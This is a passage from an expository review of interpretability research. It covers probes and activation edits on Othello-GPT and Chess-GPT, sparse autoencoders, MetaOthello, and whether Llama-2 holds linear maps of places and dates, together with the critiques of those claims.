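Of the edited network's moves, 92.0% are legal without the pawn and 85.4% are legal with it. The two boards differ by only one piece, so most moves by other pieces are legal on both. Because the percentages add up to 177.4, at least 77.4% of the moves must be legal on both boards.

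Moves that are legal on only one of the two boards are a better test of the edit. Moving the missing pawn is legal only on the original board, and such moves account for most of the unedited network's low score of 40.5%, because Karvonen picked a piece the network was likely to move. Other moves are legal only after the pawn is removed, such as moving the queen from d3 to c2 in his example.

The edit could have produced much of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0% just by discouraging moves by one piece, which wouldn't require a board representation. But at least 6.6% of the edited network's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only on the altered board. The unedited network almost never plays a move that is illegal on the real board, so the edit must have also led the network to play newly legal moves. That is good evidence that the network uses its board representation, though the test is cruder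 than the one for Othello, and 8% of the edited network's moves were still illegal on the altered board.

The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probes gave less distinct readings for the other pawns. The pawns' directions may overlap because they share a type and an owner, and subtracting one would then weaken the others.

Karvonen tried to improve the edit by adjusting its strength to each position. If A is the activation vector, P the probe's direction and V the vector to subtract, then the strength

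s = (A·P − t) / (V·P)

brings the probe's score for the piece to a chosen target t. Nanda had suspected that setting the coordinate to a fixed value would work better in Othello. In chess it did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using one strength throughout. When Karvonen instead searched for a strength that worked in each position, about 98% of moves were legal, but this uses the answer to choose the edit.

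#### Why a test at the last layer misses this

Balogh and Jelasity concluded instead that, in most of their chess networks, the board a probe reads has no causal role in the prediction. At the last layer, they compared the direction that would most reduce the probe's error with the direction that would most improve the predicted move. The two were almost at right angles, so making the probe's board more accurate at that layer would barely affect the move.

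Karvonen's edits to single layers suggest why. For the eight-layer network, the share of moves legal on the altered board after an edit at each layer was:

| Edited layer | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

With no edit at all, the figure is 41.0%. An edit after the last layer therefore achieves almost nothing, while one after the fifth layer is nearly as good as editing several layers. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello. By the last layer the network has already chosen its move, so a test there can't show whether it used the board earlier. (Edits at the first two layers make things worse than no edit, presumably because they damage the computation before a proper board exists.)

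Balogh and Jelasity also used an adversary that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. On the Lichess network, it was less effective than an opponent playing at random. When the network did make an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the probe's board about four times out of five. In those cases, a linear probe could recover the board accurately enough to rule out the move, but the network still played it. The network evidently also makes errors when choosing a move from the board, which fits the finding that Othello-GPT uses some shortcuts.

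### A direction for playing strength

In random Othello games, the only hidden variable is the state of the game. In human games, the players' skill is another, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. A network predicting the next move would benefit from estimating how good the players are.

Karvonen looked for an estimate of the players' skill in the network, using their Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. A linear probe that predicted White's rating between turns 25 and 35 was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 on a random network. Most of the players had similar ratings, so he also tested an easier task, telling players below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and about 69% on a random one. This is weaker than the board result, but about 30 turns of play are limited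 evidence of a player's skill.

He then made a *skill vector* by averaging the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. He added this vector to the activations, or subtracted it, while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. The table shows win rates in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

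| Network and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The fall in the last column is not surprising by itself, since many kinds of damage would make a network play worse, though Karvonen checked that over 98% of the network's moves stayed legal. The improvement in play is more telling. The vector helped little in games that began from the standard position, but it multiplied the larger network's win rate by 2.6 in games that began after 20 random moves.

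Karvonen thinks random moves look like beginners' play, so the network predicts more beginners' moves. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random moves as low-skill. Adding the vector then restores some of the strength the network already had. If this is right, the network's choice of move depends on an estimate of the players' skill as well as on the board, and a researcher who looked only for a board representation would miss that estimate.

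### Finding the board without labels

A linear probe can find only the features researchers train it to find. This limitation caused the original mistake with Othello, and nobody has a full list of labels to try for ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this by finding features in the activations without labels. Researchers can test how well they work on Othello and chess, where the correct features are known in advance.

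A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where the d's are fixed directions, b is a constant vector and the f's are strengths that can't be negative. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of these on Chess-GPT and another 500 on the random-game Othello-GPT, using activations after the sixth layer. Each autoencoder had 4,096 or 8,192 features to describe vectors of 512 numbers.

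They scored the autoencoders in two ways. *Coverage* measures how well the best single feature detects each fact about the board, such as "my knight is on f3". *Reconstruction* measures how much of the whole board one can recover by combining the features that are at least 95% reliable about some square. Both are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1, and the table gives the best results.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
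|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board, and nearly all of it in Othello. (An appendix to the same paper gives 0.67 for reconstruction in chess, without explaining the difference.) The autoencoders' coverage was only about half that of the probes, because many features stand for a combination of facts, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Such a feature is reliable when it is active, but it misses positions that have the pawn on e4 without the knight on f3.

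The autoencoders were trained without labels, but Karvonen and colleagues scored them using 1,000 games with known boards to find out what each feature stood for. A language model has no equivalent set of known states to check against, so a researcher would have to guess the features' meaning. The gap between 0.85 and 0.98 also means that an autoencoder can miss information that the network represents linearly.

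They also tested linear probes on more strategic facts about chess. The probes detected perfectly whether the player to move was in check, but scored only 0.68 for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and 0.67 for pins (pieces that can't move without exposing the king). Probes on a random network scored about zero for both, so training had produced some of this information. Chess-GPT may compute the rest nonlinearly, in a different layer, or not at all, so a linear representation of the board doesn't guarantee that everything the board implies is also represented linearly.

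### One network, several sets of rules

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT each learned one game with one set of rules. A language model learns from text produced by many different processes, which may conflict. Chawla and colleagues studied a small version of this problem with a family of games they call MetaOthello. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million random games of one kind, or on 40 million split equally between two kinds. Besides ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, there were three variants:

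- In *NoMidFlip*, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line. If it captures three discs, the middle one keeps its colour.
- In *DelFlank*, captured discs disappear, the game starts from a more spread-out position, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs.
- *Iago* is ordinary Othello with the tokens shuffled, so that each token stands for a different square.

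All the networks learned their games almost perfectly, and in each variant linear probes could read whether a square was "mine", "theirs" or "empty". This is harder in DelFlank than in Othello because a square can become empty again after someone has played on it.

#### Does the network share one board?

A network trained on two games uses much the same directions to represent the board in both. If it kept the games apart, probes trained on each game should point in unrelated directions. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity between matching directions was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank it was lower, at about 0.67, but still high enough for edits to work with the other game's probe.

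Iago's directions, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.03 with the Classic ones, no more than chance. When Chawla and colleagues rotated the 512-dimensional space to align the two sets as closely as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98. That is far above the 0.68 reached by shuffled directions, which is itself high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom.

A second test makes the match more convincing. The researchers estimated a single rotation from the activations for corresponding Classic and Iago games, pooling all layers. They then gave the network a new Classic game, rotated the residual stream at one layer and let the remaining layers run. When they applied the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the correct Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions for Iago were much worse than uniform guessing.

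Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. That is a fair description of the representation's shape, but a shared shape doesn't guarantee that one linear probe will work across two notations for the same thing. The network stored the shape twice, in nearly unrelated directions, so a probe trained on Classic games would presumably be useless on Iago games.

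#### When the rules conflict

Classic and NoMidFlip have the same starting position and the same test for legal moves, so one list of moves is often legal in both games and yet leads to two different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture,

P(move) = P(Classic | moves so far) × P(move | Classic board) + P(NoMidFlip | moves so far) × P(move | NoMidFlip board)

and to compute it a network needs some trace of both boards and an estimate of which game it is in.

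The network seems to use one common board representation and add to it where the games differ. The more often a square differed between the two games, the less similar its Classic and NoMidFlip directions were. By the last layer, this relationship accounted for 95% of the variation between squares. From layer 5 on, a linear probe could also read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy.

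Chawla and colleagues traced that estimate to a short path through the network. The MLP in layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the signal to that layer's MLP. They tested the path on move lists that were still legal in both games, and measured how the network divided its probability among next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in Classic normally got 48% of that probability. Pushing the path towards Classic raised their share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The same kind of push on the next most important head in layer 5 changed nothing.

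In a related experiment, pushing the model towards NoMidFlip in layer 5 changed its moves but hardly affected how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board afterwards. So the signal appears to determine which version of a disputed square the later layers act on, without changing the model's representation of the board. The signal matters only in rare cases, and removing the path lowered the total probability of legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%.

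The network trained on Classic and DelFlank behaved differently. DelFlank allows so many moves at each turn that any particular list of moves is unlikely in it. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic after five moves, 19 after ten and at most one after twelve. A longer list legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from Classic, and the network processes it as a Classic game. On such lists, a probe in layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%.

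A push towards DelFlank in layer 5 had no effect here, but one in layer 2 or 3 shifted the network's predictions towards moves that are legal in DelFlank. Pushing in layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board in layer 5 from 67% to 77%. The network had apparently selected Classic in its first few layers and computed only part of the DelFlank board. Each network was trained only once, on an equal mixture of two games, and uneven mixtures might give different results. But the results show that a probe can fail even when its labels are correct. On ordinary DelFlank games, the same network predicts moves almost perfectly and a linear probe reads the board well, yet a researcher who tested only the ambiguous lists might conclude that the network had never learned to track the DelFlank board.

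## Do Llama-2 models hold linear maps of places and dates?

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from the activations of Llama-2, Meta's family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They cited the Othello results as evidence that a network trained on next-token prediction can learn a world model. Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people and events, with fairly high accuracy.

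An Othello board changes with every move, but Lima's latitude is fixed and rarely appears in the input text. If a probe can read that latitude from a model's activations, the model must have stored it, or something closely correlated with it, during training. The probes therefore test for stored facts rather than for a state the model updates as it processes text. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this limit, calling maps and timelines ingredients of a world model rather than a "dynamic causal world model" in their own right.

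### Six lists of names

They compiled 186,669 names in six datasets, each name with a known location or date:

| Dataset | Names | Examples | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica, Caspian Sea | latitude and longitude |
| USA | 29,997 | Fenway Park, Columbia University, Riverside County | latitude and longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge, Trump International Hotel | latitude and longitude |
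| Historical figures | 37,539 | Cleopatra, Dante Alighieri, Carl Sagan | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 |
| Art and entertainment | 31,321 | Stephen King's *It*, Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody" | release date, 1950 to 2020 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines on current events | publication date, 2010 to 2020 |

The world places came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, since a model may never have learned about more obscure ones. For the historical figures, they took the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. The data overrepresent the English-speaking world, and Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the list has far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

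About a quarter of the world places had names that included a state or province, such as "Dallas County, Iowa", which gives away the location. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not simply read the vector for the word "Iowa". But the state's name is still in the input, and attention heads can carry information about it forward to the last word.

### Reading a coordinate from a vector

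They ran the model on each name alone and saved the residual stream vector after every layer at the name's last token, the first position with access to the whole name. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

A coordinate is a number rather than a label, so the probe is a regression instead of a classifier. Gurnee and Tegmark used *ridge regression*, which finds the weights

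Ŵ = argmin ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

Here A has one row of activations per name, Y holds the true coordinates, and W holds the weights. The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could otherwise fit chance patterns in its training data. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and they chose it by checking how well a probe fitted to all but one of the training names predicted the coordinates of the one left out.

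Their main score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the average scores below 0. Here is an invented example with four cities at rounded latitudes, whose average is 30°:

| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
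|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 50 | 100 | 900 |
| Prague | 50 | 50 | 0 | 400 |
| Caracas | 10 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Quito | 0 | 10 | 100 | 900 |

R² is 1 − 300/2,600, or 0.88, even though three of the four predictions are off by 10 degrees (about 1,100 kilometres). On a world map, an R² near 0.9 means the probe puts places in roughly the right region.

The paper also reports a *proximity error*, because missing by 500 kilometres is worse on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Suppose a probe puts Oslo 300 kilometres from its true location. If 20 out of 1,000 places have predicted positions within 300 kilometres of the real Oslo, Oslo's proximity error is 0.02. Random placement would give 0.5 on average.

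### What the probes found

These R² values are for names left out of the probes' training data and come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probes had one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Dataset | 7b, linear | 7b, nonlinear | 13b, linear | 13b, nonlinear | 70b, linear | 70b, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
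| USA | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Art and entertainment | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The linear scores rise with model size in every dataset. New York City has the lowest scores by far, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its places are obscure. They suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities.

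Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, an older family of open models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that it scored much lower than Llama-2. They suspected that the cause was training data, since Llama-2 learned from 2 trillion tokens and Pythia from 300 billion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, later ran the same probes on one model from each family. Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 for places and 0.78 for years of death, almost exactly the published values, while Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 and 0.70. These two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

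In all the models, accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

The nonlinear probes hardly helped, beating the linear ones in nine of the 18 comparisons, by at most 0.02, and losing in the other nine. The largest loss was on headlines with the smallest model, where the nonlinear probe scored 0.467 and the linear probe 0.564. A nonlinear probe can closely imitate a linear one, so losses like this probably mean that it overfitted. But in Othello, nonlinear probes for black and white scored over 20 percentage points higher than linear ones. That gap was the sign that something was wrong with the labels, and there is no similar gap for latitude, longitude and calendar years.

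The one consistent exception is the world dataset, where the nonlinear probe was 0.015 to 0.020 better on all three models. This small gain fits with *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), which studied models that turn whole texts into vectors, including OpenAI's ada-002, and suggests that they represent longitude nonlinearly. Gurnee and Tegmark say only that space and time are "at the very least" linearly decodable.

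#### Changing the prompt

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the result depends on the words before the name. Prompting the 70-billion-parameter model for a place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference to the probe's scores. This makes sense because later text could depend on any of several facts about the place, so retrieving the main ones as soon as the name appears helps the model predict that text. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they had expected, and writing names in capitals lowered them less. The coordinates in the residual stream are therefore not fixed for each name, and irrelevant context can disturb them. For headlines, a probe did better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word, which suggests that the model gathers information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

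#### Repeating the result on other models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world dataset through many other models, including GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and several BERT-style models. Even tiny models yielded a recognisable map, and R² rose with size in each family. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as Pythia-1B, which is three times larger.

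Larger models have wider vectors, so their probes have more weights to fit, which might explain the rising scores. Godey and colleagues checked this by joining each vector to a copy of itself, and accuracy fell slightly. This control is weak because a copy gives a linear probe no new information. Barenholtz used a better test, compressing every model's vectors to the same 300 dimensions. Llama-2-7B's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude, so vector width explains little.

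As models grew, errors fell on every continent but became more unequal between countries. Godey and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which reflects relative gaps and so can rise even when errors fall in every country. Errors tended to be smaller for places whose country's name appeared often in a sample of Pythia's training text, though the correlation was mild.

Linear probes have recovered positions in two other settings. *More than Correlation* (2023) decoded city coordinates from DeBERTa-v2, a BERT-type model. In *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan (2024) used Llama-2 to predict where 117 anatomical landmarks lie in the body. The best linear probe had an average error of 6.9 in their normalised units, compared with 7.3 for a nonlinear probe on the same model. Copying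 the position of the landmark with the most similar name gave an error of 20.7. The test set had only about 35 landmarks, so these results are suggestive at most.

These results all cover models from 2023 or earlier. The largest models released since then may store places differently.

### Could the probe be drawing the map itself?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection to their own result, which is that a model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where each country is.

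Suppose that a model gives each country its own direction, at right angles to all the others. With three countries, the activations for their places would be

Norway = (1, 0, 0), Kenya = (0, 1, 0), Chile = (0, 0, 1)

A linear probe can then compute

latitude = 62·x₁ + 0·x₂ − 35·x₃

This puts Bergen at 62° north, Mombasa on the equator and Valparaíso at 35° south, all within about four degrees of their true latitudes. But the map is in the weights 62, 0 and −35, which the probe learned from its training labels. The activations don't place Kenya between Norway and Chile, because the three vectors are all the same distance from each other.

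A high R² can't rule this out. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of places in each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.911 that Llama-2-70b achieved. Guessing the average year of death for a person's century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A model that perfectly stored each place's country and each person's century, but no geometry, would have beaten every score that Gurnee and Tegmark report for world places and historical figures.

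#### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark's main test was to train a probe without any places from one country and then apply it to that country. In the example above, a probe trained without Kenya gives x₂ a weight of zero, so it puts every Kenyan place at the same default point. If the model instead has a direction that means "further north", a probe can learn it from the other countries and apply it to Kenya.

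They repeated this for each country, and for each state, borough, century, decade and year in the other datasets. In a related test, they left out a whole type of entity, such as natural landmarks or books, to see whether the model uses one direction for the latitudes of cities and another for those of lakes. These are the average proximity errors for Llama-2-70b:

| Dataset | Block left out | Block in training | Block left out of training | Type in training | Type left out of training |
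|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| USA | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Art and entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a country more than doubles the error, from 0.071 to 0.164, but the error is still well below the 0.5 of random placement. The predictions for missing countries also tend to lie in the right direction from the centre of the map, though at the wrong distance. Country membership alone can't explain this, because a probe that relied only on membership would place every missing country at the same point.

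The small increases in error for dates are less impressive than they look, because a probe can place a missing century by interpolating between the centuries on either side. A figure from the 1400s probably resembles figures from both the 1300s and the 1500s. The probe does badly on New York City, where a missing borough has an error of 0.433, not far from chance.

The directions mostly generalize across types of entity. The main exception is art and entertainment, where the error rises from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ranked these items well by date, so Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the error to a shift in the average, since songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades.

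#### Why the evidence is weak

Gurnee and Tegmark call the results for missing countries and states only "weak evidence" that the probes extract a map the model has learned. They suggest that the model has its own coordinates and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. That would explain why missing countries end up in the right direction but at the wrong distance.

But they admit that a hierarchy of simpler features could produce the same pattern. If the example had three more directions, for "in Africa", "in the tropics" and "English widely spoken", Kenyan places would share them with places in Uganda and Tanzania. A probe trained on those countries but not Kenya would then put Kenya in roughly the right part of Africa, even though the model represented only overlapping categories and not distance or compass direction.

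The 0.5 baseline also favours the map because it assumes random placement. Under the rival explanation, places from a missing country would land at one default point, or near their neighbours if the model stores wider regions, and either pattern could score better than 0.5 on average.

Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the first few *principal components*, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, because a probe that reads thousands of dimensions can memorise more easily. These probes recovered the rank order of places and dates from a small number of components, while R² improved more slowly as components were added. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that space and time account for much of the variation in the activations, and that the probe needs the additional components to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years. The result shows that location is a prominent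 feature, but it would also be prominent if the model stored only categories such as continent and country.

### What is left once the country is known

A model with a real map should put places in the right order within a country, where knowing the country doesn't help. Barenholtz tested this by subtracting each country's average from both the true and the predicted positions and correlating what remained. The correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.20 and 0.12 in Pythia-2.8B. Within centuries, Llama-2's predictions of when people died correlated only 0.12 with the true dates. Replacing each place's predicted position with the average prediction for its country raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so most of the differences it predicted within countries were noise.

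These low correlations understate what the activations contain. A probe trained on the whole world gets nearly all its score from placing locations in the right country, so training does little to improve its accuracy within countries. Barenholtz also removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so even a perfect map would score very little once the differences between countries were removed. The new probe's overall R² of at most 0.01 is therefore not evidence against a map.

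Every place in Gurnee and Tegmark's USA dataset is in one country, yet the probe on Llama-2-70b reached an R² of 0.864. This also indicates that the model must store something finer than the country, although knowing each place's state might be enough to reach that score.

Barenholtz then left whole continents out of the probe's training data, so it couldn't rely on neighbouring countries. Every representation he tested did worse than guessing the average position, with R² for Llama-2-7B at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the probe was trained without places in the Americas, its median longitude error there was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees under a random split. Leaving out blocks of several centuries lowered R² for years of death from 0.78 under a random split to 0.19.

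These failures are evidence against a single straight axis for longitude that works worldwide, but they don't rule out a map altogether. With the Americas missing, many directions in the activations fit the remaining places equally well, and the training data give ridge regression no basis for picking one that also works across the Atlantic. A linear probe would also extrapolate badly if the model's map were curved.

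Gurnee and Tegmark suggest a sensible middle position. They conjecture that the model may use a "discretized hierarchical mesh", locating each place by combining reference points at several scales, perhaps a continent, a country and a province. Larger models would have more reference points and finer scales. This differs from the objection's list of unrelated categories only if the reference points are themselves arranged like a map. The tests with missing countries support such an arrangement, but the tests with missing continents do not.

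### How much of the map is already in the words?

Researchers could extract rough maps from text long before large language models. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from how often words occur together. Louwerse and Benesh did the same for Middle-earth in 2012, using only the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2021, Liétard and others found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred cities and that the 2021 study tested only small models. They did not run a simple text baseline on their own data, but two papers from 2026 did.

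#### Spelling

Garg trained ordinary regressions on only the spelling of each name, using counts of two- to four-character sequences. The table shows how much these regressions explain, and what share of the remaining possible improvement Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes achieved.

| Dataset | R² from spelling alone | Share recovered, 7b | Share recovered, 70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
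| USA | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Art and entertainment | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Names alone reveal a good deal about places and dates, because a regression can learn which letter patterns are common in a region or period, and some names contain the answer, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does. For the world and the United States, however, the probes on Llama-2-70b recover much more location information than spelling provides.

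Llama-2 models do not hold a linear map of New York City. Spelling alone scores 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37, and Llama-2-70b's score of 0.359 lies inside that interval. Names in this dataset often contain boroughs or numbers, which larger models may just be better at using. These scores therefore do not support the suggestion that large models were beginning to form maps of single cities.

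#### Fixed word vectors

Barenholtz replaced the activations with fixed word vectors, which encode which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on which set of vectors he used. One reason they work is that thousands of words are associated more with eastern or western places. The vectors for eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places are closer to words such as "ucla" and "purdue".

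Averaging word vectors doesn't distinguish Paris in Texas from Paris in France. Barenholtz therefore also used a set with one vector per Wikipedia article, so that each vector belongs to one place or person. All the scores below are for places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error, km | Year of death, R² | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
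| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places, and their R² on years of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words.

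The article vectors do worse on median error, which for places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. R² doesn't show this difference because it squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh high precision elsewhere. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have two advantages. Each vector is already tied to a particular place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. They show that word associations can carry this much geography once the place is known, but they don't show that Llama-2's map contains nothing more than such associations.

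Othello has no equivalent of this baseline, because who owns the disc on f5 after thirty moves depends on the game, and a fixed vector for the token "f5" can't record that. Since a fixed vector for "Lima" can record where Lima is, a successful linear probe on place names is weaker evidence of computation inside the network than a successful linear probe on an Othello board.

#### Why word associations contain a map

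Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such simple statistics produce coordinates that a linear probe can read. Word-vector methods learn from how much more often two words i and j appear near each other than chance would predict, which is approximately

log( P_ij / (P_i · P_j) )

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. Karkada and colleagues assume that for places or years, this quantity depends only on the distance between them. For example, 1910 and 1920 should be as strongly associated as 1950 and 1960. They find that the assumption fits real text well for dates.

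From this they derive the shape of the word vectors. If x is a year's position on the timeline, scaled to run from −1 to 1, the vector's principal components are waves,

( a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₃ sin k₃x, … )

apart from constants that centre and scale them. The faster waves have smaller amplitudes a. A linear probe can recover x by adding up enough of these waves with suitable weights, in the same way that a Fourier series can build a straight line out of sines. In an idealised version of the problem, they prove that with r components the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for time and as 1/√r for a two-dimensional map.

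The theory also offers another explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's result with principal components. The slowest wave rises over most of the timeline, so it alone puts most items in the right order, but exact dates require the faster waves. A probe would then recover rank order from a few components and need more to reach a high R², whether or not the model has a separate coordinate system that the probe must convert.

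Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word vectors, text-embedding models and the internal activations of a large language model. For the 48 contiguous US states, all three had leading components that varied slowly across the map, much as the theory predicts. The word vectors for the months stayed in the correct order even after the researchers deleted every count of two months appearing together, because seasonal words such as "ski" carry the same information. Geographic layouts are probably similarly robust, because many words for food, languages and climate depend on location.

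If this is right, Gurnee and Tegmark posed too sharp a choice when they asked whether models learn superficial statistics or a representation of the real world. The statistics of text about a round, connected world reflect the shape of that world, and a model that compresses the text well ends up with something like a map. No probe on place names can determine whether the model then uses that map to answer questions.

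## Does Llama-2 use those directions, and is one straight line enough?

The best evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board representation comes from editing its activations along the probe's directions. The equivalent experiment would shift Llama-2's activations for a city along the probe's longitude direction, or those for a song along the release-date direction, then ask the model where the city is or when the song was released. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons instead of running this experiment, and other researchers tried the edits later.

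### Neurons that follow place and time

An MLP neuron reads the residual stream along one direction and writes its output back along another. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose reading or writing direction nearly matched a probe's. They found several whose activations tracked the true location or date for every type of name in the datasets. The activation of one, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The model learned these neurons only from next-word prediction, so it must itself make some use of directions close to the probe's.

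To see what neuron 3610 does, they fixed its value on every token of a prompt ending "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. Varying the value could change the predicted token for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). But because they fixed the neuron on the last token too, it may have raised the score of a digit directly, without changing anything the model stores about the work.

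They also switched off four neurons, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and entertainment. For each neuron, they listed the ten tokens whose loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a rise of 2 means this probability fell by a factor of about 7 (e²).

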